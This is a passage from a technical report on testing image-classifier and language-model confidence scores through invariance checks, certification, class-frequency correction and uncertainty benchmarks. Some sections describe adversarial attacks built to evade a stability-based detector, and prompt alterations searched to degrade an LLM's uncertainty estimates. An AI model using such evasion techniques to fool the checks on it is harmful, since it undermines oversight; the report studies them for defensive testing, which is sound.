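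Stability also did little to identify confident errors, where users need the most help. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, the AUROC was 0.508 for LS, 0.692 for CS and 0.773 for the logit margin. With six transformations, LS can take only seven values, and most confident predictions probably keep their class under all six, so LS gives them the same score whether they are right or wrong. Each evaluation had only about 15 confident errors among about 600 confident predictions, so the figures from any single evaluation are imprecise.

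Computing CS also requires seven runs per image instead of one, and on a laptop graphics processor it took 7.9 to 15.2 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

### Comparing images with the same margin

To test the redundancy condition more directly, Kalita and Singh compared correct and wrong predictions with similar margins. They took the 84 evaluations in the first two groups, divided the images in each evaluation into tenths by logit margin, and kept the tenths with at least five correct and five wrong predictions. Within each remaining tenth, they used the average size of the change in the logits to predict which images the classifier got wrong.

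The AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. It was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. LS did slightly better within the tenths, at 0.535, although some of this may come from remaining differences in margin within each tenth. Adding both measures to a logistic model based on the margin raised the AUROC by 0.003.

Correct and wrong predictions moved by similar amounts. Most of the images whose predicted class changed had small margins, so ranking by margin had already identified them as doubtful.

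This is strong evidence against using the size of the movement, but it doesn't fully test the redundancy condition, which concerns images with the same full set of logits. Two images with equal margins can differ in all their other logits. The size of the movement also doesn't distinguish changes that make the classifier more confident from changes that make it less confident.

### Why averaging can help when disagreement does not

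One score based on transformed copies did beat the MSP. Kalita and Singh used test-time augmentation on the networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging the predictions over mirrored copies and copies shifted by two pixels. This score had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the MSP. The result contradicted their written prediction that no score of this type would beat the MSP on ordinary images.

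They explain the difference by what the two methods do with the copies. Averaging can improve the estimate of the class probabilities, whereas LS and CD measure how much the copies disagree, but not which value they cluster around. In this invented example, two photographs start with the same confidence and every copy keeps the original class:

| Photograph | Original | Two copies | LS | CD | CS | Average |
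|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.925 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.925 | 0.60 |

The copies make A look more trustworthy and B less so. The average reflects this, but LS, CD and CS are the same for both photographs.

The comparison on these networks is not quite fair, since the averaging used different transformations from CS. The thirteen varied designs allow a fairer comparison, because Kalita and Singh used test-time augmentation to compute both an average and a measure of agreement for them. The average had an AUROC of 0.865 and the agreement measure 0.742. But the MSP's AUROC was also 0.865, so averaging did no better than the original score. It is unclear why averaging helped one group of networks and not the other.

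The redundancy condition also applies to averaging, because the average depends only on the original logits and their changes. If the changes under mirroring and shifting were unrelated to correctness, averaging could beat the MSP only by making better use of the original logits. Alternatively, the direction of the changes may carry information about correctness. The test at a fixed margin cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it measured only the size of the changes.

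Averaging has also helped make prediction sets smaller. A prediction set is a list of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, and a shorter list is more useful. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) uses labelled images to learn how to combine the copies. On data that differed from the training data, this made the sets 14% smaller on average, while they contained the correct class as often as before. The paper traces the improvement to an effect that leaves the largest predicted probability unchanged, so the result doesn't show that averaging makes the MSP better at detecting errors.

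### When averaging does harm

Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, found that averaging lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset. The images were small medical pictures, 28 pixels wide, and the changes were stronger than those of Kalita and Singh. They included rotations of up to 15°, crops, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 30%. With 50 altered copies and no original in the average, accuracy changed as follows for the two convolutional networks:

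| Images | Small network: original | Small network: averaged | ResNet-18: original | ResNet-18: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 0.881 | 0.596 | 0.870 | 0.554 |
| Skin lesions | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.758 |
| Blood cells | 0.945 | 0.798 | 0.957 | 0.857 |

For the convolutional networks, the loss was largest with a single altered copy, and adding more copies recovered only part of it. This suggests that the copies shared a systematic error, since averaging would have removed most of any random error. Medeiros had trained the networks on unaltered images and attributes the loss to batch normalization, a step that rescales signals inside the network using averages recorded during training. Altered images shift the signals, so the recorded averages no longer match them.

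The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Updating the recorded averages reduced ResNet-18's drop on blood cells from 7.2 to 1.3 percentage points, but it made the results on bowel tissue worse. Two simpler networks listed without batch normalization also dropped by 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells. Their drops must have another cause, such as the loss of detail from cropping or rotating a 28-pixel image.

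A user who wants only a confidence score can protect accuracy by keeping the class predicted for the original image and averaging that class's probability. The score could still become worse. Averaging raised the small network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.011 to 0.136 on blood cells, but lowered ResNet-18's from 0.196 to 0.039 on skin lesions. Medeiros did not measure error detection, so a tester would have to check on labelled images whether the averaged score is better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

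### What the 2018 detector may have learned

The detector that Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained in 2018 seems to contradict these findings. It ranked errors better with transformed copies of the input than without them, whereas Kalita and Singh saw no improvement when they added LS and CD to the original scores.

The two results may be compatible, though neither group tested this. The detector received logits from every copy, so it could learn to average them or to use whether confidence rose or fell. Divergence alone did no better than the MSP, which is consistent with the later results for LS and CD. The mirrored copy was the most useful single addition to the detector, and mirroring was one of the two changes that worked for averaging in 2026.

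The 2018 classifier was also less accurate. It was right on about 70% of the STL-10 images, while the frozen convolutional networks of Kalita and Singh were right on about 95%. A weaker classifier may leave more evidence unused in its original output, which the transformed copies can then recover. The detector gained less on ImageNet, where the classifier was more accurate, which fits this explanation.

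Training two more detectors could test the inference. One would receive the original logits and the average over the copies, and the other the original logits and the amount of disagreement. If the first matched the full detector and the second barely improved on the original logits alone, averaging would explain the improvement.

### Certifying that a prediction will not flip

The inequality behind the redundancy argument also has a practical use. A large enough margin rules out a flip, so a tester can certify that a prediction is stable without transforming the image. With 99 calibration images and a permitted risk of 5%, the procedure is:

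1. Collect 99 images from the same source as the future ones. They need no labels.
2. Apply the six transformations to each image, take the largest of the six changes in the logits, and multiply its size by √2. Call the result $R$.
3. Sort the 99 values of $R$ and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. Certify a new prediction if its logit margin is above the threshold.

For $n$ images and a permitted risk $\beta$, the position of the threshold is $(n+1)(1-\beta)$, rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.95 = 95. With fewer than 19 images, a risk of 5% would put the threshold past the end of the list, so the rule would certify nothing.

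Suppose a certified prediction flips. Its margin is above the threshold, and by the inequality its $R$ is at least as large as its margin, so its $R$ is above the threshold too. As with a tolerance set from calibration images, the $R$ of a new image from the same source has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The chance that the rule certifies a prediction and one of the six transformations then flips it is therefore at most 5%.

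This limit is a percentage of all new images, not just the certified ones. If the rule certified only 10% of images, half of those could flip without breaking the guarantee.

In practice, flips were much rarer. Kalita and Singh used 1,000 calibration images in each of the 84 evaluations of frozen networks in the first two groups:

| Permitted risk | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst evaluation |
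|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

No evaluation exceeded the permitted rate of flips. At the 5% level, about one certified prediction in a thousand flipped. The rule is this conservative because it allows for the most disruptive of the six transformations and assumes the whole change in the logits works against the predicted class.

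The rule is so cautious that it leaves most predictions uncertified. At the 5% level, it certified 63.5% of the STL-10 images for transformers but only 1.2% of the CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks. A less strict alternative calculates an upper limit on the chance that a given transformation will flip the prediction for each image. In the same 84 evaluations, that limit averaged 0.235, four to five times the flip rate that Kalita and Singh observed.

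The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. At the 5% level, 98.9% of certified predictions were correct, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The rule uses only a new image's original margin, so this difference reflects how well the margin already separates correct from wrong predictions. Almost none of the 1.1% of certified predictions that were wrong can have flipped under the six transformations, so the transformations would not have exposed them.

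The guarantee covers only these six transformations at these strengths, and only new images from the same source as the calibration images. For the retinal scans of OCTMNIST, Kalita and Singh had to calibrate on a set whose mix of diagnoses differed from the test set's, so the guarantee doesn't formally apply there, although no violations occurred.

### Evidence from other groups

The closest independent comparison uses a very different classifier. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, studied CLIP, a network that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. They made 64 copies of each image by rotating, shifting, cropping and mirroring it, and used the variance of the class probabilities across the copies to detect errors. They reported the AUROC for two datasets:

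| Dataset | MSP | Variance over 64 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 0.859 | 0.529 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 0.860 | 0.434 |

A value below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tended to vary less than correct ones. Dong and colleagues suggest that CLIP's predictions are highly stable across the copies even when they are wrong. The measure itself may also contribute, because a very uncertain prediction can have a low variance. If a classifier spreads its probability thinly over a hundred classes, each class's probability is already low and can't fall much further.

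These results support the conclusion that disagreement is a poor substitute for the MSP. But they don't show whether variance would add anything to the MSP. Dong and colleagues also did not test the average over the copies as a confidence score.

Their own method gets its additional evidence from labelled examples. It uses a second network's representations to compare the image with the average of 16 training images of the predicted class, then adds this similarity to the MSP. This raised the AUROC to 0.95 on the flowers and 0.90 on the actions. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) look for extra evidence in the network's inner layers and report better results than existing methods on two networks. Unlike LS and CD, both methods use information from outside the final output.

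The MSP has also been hard to beat in other work, including the work on calibration techniques described earlier. Zhu and colleagues found that many popular methods for detecting images from unknown classes were worse than the MSP at ranking errors.

The detailed explanation for why stability adds so little still rests on one preprint, by Kalita and Singh. They used images mostly between 28 and 150 pixels wide, applied mild transformations, and froze all but the last layer of their larger networks. Findings in this area can be hard to reproduce. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce two published methods for detecting a network's errors. They had difficulty even with the original data and networks, and more difficulty with others. Kalita and Singh plan to release their code and recorded logits when their paper is published.

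Testers can run the fixed-margin comparison on their own classifier. With 1,000 labelled images and six transformations, it takes 7,000 runs. The number of errors matters more than the number of images, though. A classifier that is right 95% of the time makes only about 50 errors on 1,000 images, most of them at small margins, so testers would learn little about stability among confident predictions.

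## When the tests catch unreliable confidence and when they miss it

On ordinary images, the stability of a classifier's answers under transformation adds little information to the original confidence score. It can add more when noise or a deliberate attack has inflated that score. Other faults leave the answers completely stable, so an invariance test cannot detect them.

### Noisy images

Kalita and Singh took fourteen networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Across all these images, the consistency score separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.828, slightly below the 0.835 of the maximum softmax probability. The result depended on the type of corruption. The consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise, but was about 0.04 below it on blurred images.

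The slight blur was the most useful of the six mild changes under noise. A score based on blur alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Suppose two grainy photographs have the same logits and a confidence of 0.95 for "fox". One shows a fox, and the other shows a dog whose coat looks like a fox's because of the grain. A slight blur removes much of the grain, so the prediction stays "fox" for the first photograph and changes to "dog" for the second. The redundancy condition fails because the response to blurring separates two photographs that have identical logits.

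Stability helped most where confidence was most inflated. On noisy images, the networks' mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38. Kalita and Singh also trained detectors that combined the original confidence with label stability (LS) and confidence deviation (CD). Across the 19 corruptions, the improvement from adding LS and CD had a rank correlation of 0.88 with over-confidence. But the size of the improvement on noise depended heavily on the detector's training images:

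| Labelled images used to train the detector | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| All other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |

A detector trained without noisy images gains almost nothing, probably because a change in the predicted class means different things on different images. When a slight blur changes the predicted class of a clean photograph, the margin was usually small, which is information the detector already has. On a noisy photograph, the change may indicate that the grain produced the original prediction. On blurred images, adding LS and CD to a detector trained on the other types of corruption lowered the AUROC by 0.046.

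If confident predictions often change after a slight blur, the tester can check the images for noise, such as the grain a camera produces in poor light. A few hundred labelled images from that camera would show whether the scores are too high. CS is less useful for detecting when images have become corrupted. When thresholds were chosen on some corruptions and tested on others, a detector based on CS had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on corrupted and clean data) of 0.72, compared with 0.94 for one based on the MSP.

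### Images altered to mislead the network

Kalita and Singh also tested adversarial examples on the same fourteen networks. The attack budget, the most that any pixel value can change, was 2, 4 or 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean images from attacked ones.

| Score | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| CS | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
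| Movement of the network's internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

MSP falls below 0.5 because the attacks made the networks more confident in the wrong class than they normally are in the right one. CS still works because mild changes can partly undo the attacker's alteration. The last row is for a method that measures how far the six changes move the signals just before the final layer. It worked better than CS but requires access to the network's internals.

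The comparison with the MSP overstates the advantage of CS at the larger budgets. The MSP's AUROC of 0.023 at the largest budget means that attacked images nearly always had higher confidence than clean ones. Flagging the most confident predictions instead would give an AUROC of 0.977 at that budget and 0.895 at the middle one, both better than CS, but only 0.63 at the smallest. A user could not rely on this rule, because it would also flag the clearest ordinary photographs and would fail against an attack that left confidence at its normal level.

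These attacks took no account of the stability test. On four of the networks, Kalita and Singh also tried attackers who knew about the test and tried to keep the new prediction stable. At the middle budget, the results were:

| Attacker's emphasis on stability | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of CS, clean against attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.81 |
| Moderate | 70% | 0.67 |
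| Strong | 6% | 0.09 |

When the attacker strongly emphasized stability, attacked images were more stable than clean ones and evaded detection, but few of them still fooled the network. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker can fool the network or keep its answer stable, but rarely both. An attacker who moderately emphasizes stability is the greater concern, since 70% of the attacks still worked and detection was much weaker. Kalita and Singh tested only one such method and do not claim that CS withstands stronger ones.

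An earlier paper, *Feature Squeezing* (2017), detects attacks by simplifying an image and measuring how far the class probabilities move. One such simplification, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on attacked images from 2% to 77%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 94.8% to 89.3%. Smoothing must therefore have changed the predicted class of at least 5.5% of ordinary images, and a detector that flagged every such change would raise a false alarm on each of them.

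### Agreement under random changes

Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) propose a similar check, called DEM, for aircraft systems, where a person could examine the doubtful cases. DEM makes 1,000 copies of an image with small random changes to the pixels, counts how many keep the predicted class, and accepts the prediction if the count is high enough. This is label stability with many random copies instead of a few chosen transformations.

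DEM uses a different size of random change and a different threshold for each predicted class. It sets both by trying many combinations on images known to be genuine or attacked. The size matters because weak noise may not disturb an attacked image. When Kalita and Singh used only their mild noise, the AUROC of CS for detecting attacks was 0.583 at the smallest budget and 0.061 at the largest. Katz and colleagues considered random changes up to thirty times as large as the biggest pixel change in their attacks.

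They tested DEM on two networks trained on CIFAR-10. On one of them, a ResNet, the results averaged over the ten classes were:

| Detector | Attacked images caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DEM | 93% | 27% |
| LID | 48% | 21% |

LID (local intrinsic dimension) is an earlier method that uses signals from inside the network. Part of DEM's advantage may come from its thresholds, which were calibrated with more than twice as much weight on catching attacks as on accepting genuine images. DEM's results also varied with the class the network predicted. It judged 99% of both genuine and attacked images correctly when the prediction was "frog", but wrongly flagged 49% of genuine images when the prediction was "cat".

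The false alarms matter most when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 images were attacked and the rest were like the genuine images in this test, DEM would flag about 9 attacked images and 2,700 genuine ones. Katz and colleagues also offer a version that labels some images "unknown" and lets the user set a minimum precision, the share of its other labels that are correct. But it calculates precision as if genuine and attacked images were equally common, so it would greatly overstate its precision in detecting attacks when they are rare.

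Katz and colleagues say that their results overall do not meet aerospace certification standards, although they consider some classes good enough. Even the "frog" result is based on only 452 attacked images, too few to show that a system meets the limit they cite for the most serious failures, which is one per billion operating hours. They also removed every image that the network had misclassified without an attack, so their results do not show whether DEM detects ordinary errors.

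### Stable answers from the wrong mix of classes

On the retinal scans of OCTMNIST, an 18-layer ResNet was right only 62.9% of the time, but its label stability was 0.913, so most of its wrong answers stayed the same under the mild changes. Kalita and Singh first checked whether pretraining on everyday photographs was the cause. They trained another network of the same design only on retinal scans. It was more accurate, at 75.3%, but its label stability was even higher, at 0.953, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation.

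Class frequencies explain part of the problem. In the training data, 47.2% of the scans were normal and 8.0% showed drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers.

A classifier learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. If class $k$ had frequency $\pi_k$ in training and has frequency $\pi'_k$ in use, but the images within each class look the same as before, the corrected probability is

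$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\,\pi'_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi'_j/\pi_j}.$$

Suppose a network that has learned the training frequencies gives one scan the probabilities in the third column. Correcting them for a test set with 25% of each class changes the answer:

| Class | Training frequency | Original probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.472 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Drusen | 0.080 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
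| Abnormal blood vessels | 0.344 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Diabetic swelling | 0.105 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The correction is equivalent to adding $\ln(\pi'_k/\pi_k)$ to each class's logit. This term is +1.14 for drusen and −0.64 for normal on every image. A network without the correction therefore makes the same error on the original scan and all its copies, so comparing them cannot reveal the error.

Kalita and Singh measured the effect by how far the mean CS exceeded accuracy. Across all their OCTMNIST runs with convolutional networks, the correction reduced this gap from 0.264 to 0.162 and raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. Estimating the test frequencies from unlabelled scans reduced the gap only to 0.224. Networks with frozen features had a gap of about 0.10 to 0.13 even on scans with the same class frequencies as the training set, and the cause is unknown.

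They then reproduced the problem on CIFAR-10 by removing most of the bird and cat images from the training set but keeping the test set balanced. The last column is calculated from their figures for accuracy and the gap.

| Bird and cat images kept | Accuracy | Birds and cats recognised | LS on birds and cats | Mean CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.863 | 77% | 0.87 | 0.923 |
| 10% | 0.821 | 48% | 0.81 | 0.922 |
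| 2% | 0.749 | 9% | 0.82 | 0.924 |

Accuracy fell by 0.114 while mean CS did not change, so the gap between them grew from 0.060 to 0.175. Correcting for the class frequencies reduced it to 0.083. This is good evidence that a frequency mismatch can cause stable errors, though it doesn't explain the rest of the gap on OCTMNIST.

The mismatch also affects confidence when the classifier's answers stay the same. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examines this problem across 30 medical image tasks. A classifier might detect 80% of malignant cases and correctly clear 90% of benign ones. In a clinic where half of all cases are malignant, 89% of its "malignant" predictions are right. In a clinic where only a tenth are malignant, 47% are right. A confidence of 0.89 would be correct in the first clinic and far too high in the second.

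If the answers are stable but accuracy is low, the tester should check how many images of each class the classifier recognises and compare the class frequencies in training with those in use. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* recommends estimating the frequencies at the new site, recalibrating the scores, and then choosing the decision rule.

### Scores that are too low or never move

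An under-confident network can also pass a stability test. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network for only 50 steps. The network was right on 79.3% of images, but its mean confidence was 0.255. Its CS was 0.945, almost the same as the fully trained version's 0.955.

The score looked stable because the network gave all ten classes similar probabilities, so changes in the logits had little effect on the top probability. CD, calculated from the reported figures, is about 0.02 for this network, lower than the 0.03 for the fully trained version. Dividing the logits by a large temperature has the same effect. For the fox photograph and its mirrored copy, a temperature of 20 lowers the original confidence from 0.80 to 0.36 and shrinks the difference between the two scores from 0.05 to 0.003. CS rises because this difference shrinks while LS stays the same.

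Replacing CD with total variation or with the change in the original class's probability did not expose the fault. Only comparing confidence with accuracy did, and that requires labels. With labels, under-confidence can be easy to correct. Hekler and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the under-confident ConvNeXt network's expected calibration error on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016.

A very high score that never changes also passes every invariance test. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a compressed model that answers questions about photographs. Its confidence was about 0.999 on almost all of the 2,000 questions, but only 55.6% of its answers were right under a lenient text comparison, so it was over-confident by about 0.44. A masking test could detect such a score without labels.

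### When the transformation is at fault

A test can also raise a false alarm when the transformation changes the correct answer. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) examines five tools that alter images until a classifier changes its prediction. Two people then classified each altered image. Among the altered photographs of house numbers that people still recognised as house numbers, the original label was correct for an average of only 38%. The other 62% would be false alarms, because the original label no longer applied.

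Automatic checks do not solve this problem. The two in the study agreed with people 78% of the time on whether an image was valid, but they judge only whether it resembles the training data. One tool turned images of the digit 5 into house numbers that people accepted as valid 90% of the time, but only 9% of the accepted images still showed a 5. Such failures are probably much rarer with a fixed 10% change in brightness, because these tools searched specifically for images that changed the classifier's answer.

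Cropping can change the answer without making the image look unnatural, and the invariance relation does not apply to such crops. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, averaged a network's predictions over 30 mirrored, cropped and enlarged versions of each ImageNet photograph. Accuracy improved overall, but for an 18-layer network, a little over a third of the changed labels were wrong. In one case, the prediction changed from "palace" to "dome", the part of the building that the crops emphasised. In a separate set of flower photographs, crops often cut out the white stamens that distinguish bougainvilleas from other flowers.

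An unfamiliar transformation can lower a classifier's accuracy even when the label and most of the evidence survive. Medeiros found that replacing each original bowel-tissue image with one altered copy lowered an 18-layer network's accuracy by up to 43 percentage points. On blood cells, averaging over 25 altered copies lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 90.1% with changes in brightness, contrast and blur, and to 88.1% with flips, rotations and crops. If confidence falls as far as accuracy on the altered images, the score is working properly and the classifier needs improvement. The lower accuracy matters only if such images will occur in use.

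### Symptoms and follow-up checks

The same test result can have several causes, so the tester needs a second check before blaming the confidence score.

| Symptom | Possible cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions change after a slight blur | Noise or a deliberate attack | Look for grain or tampering; compare confidence with accuracy on labelled images of the same kind |
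| Answers are stable, but the classifier rarely predicts some classes | Different class frequencies in training and in use | Measure accuracy for each class; correct for the new frequencies |
| Answers are stable, but all scores are low | Under-confidence | Compare mean confidence with accuracy |
| Nearly every input gets the same high score | A score that ignores the evidence | Hide the object or blur the image heavily; measure AUROC on labelled images |
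| Only one transformation causes failures | A changed label, lost evidence or unfamiliar images | Ask people to label the altered images, then measure accuracy on them |
| A transformation never changes any score | A transformation with no effect, or a constant output | Measure the pixel distance; compare the scores of different images |

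## Applying the tests to language models

Testers can check the invariance and decrease relations on a language model if it chooses from a fixed list or gives a short answer that someone can mark right or wrong. For example, the model might sort complaints into categories, answer a multiple-choice exam or name the year of a battle. An essay has no single correct answer, so a confidence score for one would have no clear meaning.

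### Where the score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a softmax probability for every token in its vocabulary. For a multiple-choice question, a program can read the logits of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the point where the answer belongs and apply softmax to those four alone. The largest of the four resulting probabilities is a maximum softmax probability, as in an image classifier. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) obtained confidence this way from two small models. Applying softmax to only the four letters makes their probabilities add up to 100%, which hides the fact that the smaller model gave them only 79% of the probability across all tokens.

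A longer answer has one probability per token. The usual score averages their logarithms over the $L$ tokens $s_1, \dots, s_L$ of the answer to question $x$:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ln P(s_l \mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1},x)$$

If a model gives "Denver" a probability of 0.90 and then "Broncos" 0.80, the whole answer has a probability of 0.72, and the average per token is 0.85. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. But a token can also have a low probability because the model could have phrased the same answer differently.

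Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers avoids some of this problem. The tester asks the same question several times, and the model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. If eight of ten answers are "Denver Broncos", the confidence is 0.8. This method needs only the model's text output, but the model has to run ten times.

Finally, the tester can prompt the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The model generates this number as text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the agreement among samples.

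### How the two relations carry over

| Change | Expected confidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Nearly unchanged | The new wording asks a different question |
| One or two typos | Nearly unchanged | A typo alters a number or a name |
| Unrelated earlier chat | Nearly unchanged | The chat contains a hint |
| Options in another order | Nearly unchanged for each option's text, whatever its letter | An option such as "all of the above" depends on its position |
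| Needed fact deleted | Lower on average | The model already knows the fact, or the options give it away |

Paraphrases need the closest inspection. *PCS* (2025), a method that scores confidence by rewriting the input, turns "The White House strongly criticized the US Supreme Court" into a sentence saying that the White House "didn't weakly criticize" the court. The new sentence would also be true if the White House hadn't criticized the court at all.

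*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a second model to screen out such changes. This model estimates the probability that the original implies the rewrite and the probability that the rewrite implies the original, and the smaller of the two must exceed a threshold. If the test checked only whether the original implies the rewrite, it would accept "The ferry leaves at 14:10" as a paraphrase of "The ferry leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes", even though the rewrite omits the duration. People should still read a sample of the rewrites.

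### A ferry question

Suppose a model must choose between 15:35, 15:45, 15:55 and 16:05. The tester records the probability that the model assigns to the letter of the correct answer, 15:45, and the confidence that the model states. The model chooses 15:45 every time.

| Version | Letter probability | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Original: A ferry leaves at 14:10 and the crossing takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive? | 0.86 | 0.95 |
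| Paraphrase 1: A ferry departing at 14:10 needs 95 minutes to cross. What time does it get in? | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase 2: The crossing takes 95 minutes. If the ferry sails at 14:10, when does it dock? | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase 3: A ferry sets off at 14:10 and reaches the other side 95 minutes later. What time is it then? | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase 4: A ferry leaves at ten past two in the afternoon and crosses in an hour and 35 minutes. When does it arrive? | 0.62 | 0.95 |
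| Fact deleted: A ferry leaves at 14:10. When does it arrive? | 0.41 | 0.90 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, the letter probability violates the invariance relation only on paraphrase 4. That paraphrase asks for the same time but requires an extra conversion, so it may be harder for the model. If accuracy also falls on many questions reworded this way, the lower confidence may be right.

Removing the crossing time lowers the letter probability by 0.45, but the tester cannot tell from one question whether that is enough. Suppose the tester deletes the needed fact from 200 such questions and the model still picks the original answer on 52 of them, an accuracy of 0.26, which is close to guessing. If the confidences in the last row are typical, the letter probability is too high by 0.15 and the stated number by 0.64. The stated number did not change under paraphrase, but it also barely changed when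 the fact was missing.

### Repeating the unchanged prompt

Sampled answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 80% of the time, and the tester estimates agreement from ten samples. Two such estimates from the same prompt will differ by 0.14 on average. With a tolerance of 0.10, an unchanged question would violate the invariance relation about 39% of the time, because the estimates would differ by 0.2 or more.

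Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt provide a baseline:

1. Run the original prompt twice for each question, with the same number of samples each time, and calculate the confidence from each batch.
2. Run the paraphrase with the same number of samples and settings.
3. Compare the violation rate between the two original batches with the rate between the first original batch and the paraphrase.

If two batches from the original wording differ by more than the tolerance on 31% of the questions, and the paraphrase batch differs from the original on 38%, the new wording adds only 7 percentage points to the baseline. Larger batches reduce that baseline. With 100 samples per batch, the average difference in the example would be about 0.05.

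The same correction applies to changed answers. If a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, two runs on the same prompt will give different answers 32% of the time. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that paraphrasing usually changed overall accuracy only modestly. On individual questions, however, models switched between right and wrong answers, with mismatch rates of over 23% in the worst cases. A tester who measures a mismatch rate from sampled answers should subtract the rate found by repeating the same prompt before attributing the rest to the wording.

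Letter probabilities read from the logits need no sampling, so their baseline should be almost zero. This no longer holds if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning, and therefore the letter probabilities, may differ between runs.

### Whether a score still ranks errors well

In the broadest comparison of such scores, *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 methods on Llama-3-8B and 16 of them on GPT-4o-mini. They studied a different question from the invariance relation. Seven of the 19 methods use token probabilities, seven compare sampled answers, three use signals from inside the network, and two prompt the model to judge its own answer. The tests used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

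Bakman and colleagues changed the prompts in three ways:

- **Earlier chat:** They put three earlier questions and answers before the question, either of the same kind or from the other dataset.
- **Typos:** They replaced, swapped, deleted or inserted one character at random, and in a further test two.
- **Altered prompt:** They told the model to be confident and avoid hesitation. For GPT-4o-mini, an automated search looked for the wording that did the most damage to three of the methods.

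They measured each method by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR). This takes the area under the curve of precision against the share of answers rejected, and rescales it so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Precision is one minus risk, so the measure is closely related to the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). In the ten-image example at the start, the AURC was 0.116 for the mixed score, 0.30 for a random order and 0.065 for a perfect one. The mixed score's PRR would be (0.30 − 0.116) / (0.30 − 0.065), or 0.78.

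Earlier chat did little or no harm to most methods, though it did harm one that uses the network's attention signals. Most methods also withstood typos, even two per question. Telling the model to be confident did more harm, especially to the token-probability methods on GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compare sampled answers were more resistant.

Like AUROC, the PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay stable while individual scores change. If typos lowered every score by 0.20 and left the answers unchanged, the PRR would not change. But if all scores lie between 0.94 and 0.96, changes of 0.02, small enough for any sensible tolerance, can reverse the ranking. The PRR can also change because the model answers each altered prompt afresh and may make different errors.

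The level of the scores matters once a user sets a threshold. In another experiment, Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share caught on TriviaQA was from the target. These are the average misses for Llama-3-8B:

| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Threshold set on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.103 |
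| Probability of "true" when asked to check the answer | 0.035 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.280 |

Stated confidence did not meet the target even when the dataset stayed the same, perhaps because the model uses only a few different numbers. A threshold then accepts or rejects large groups of answers at once.

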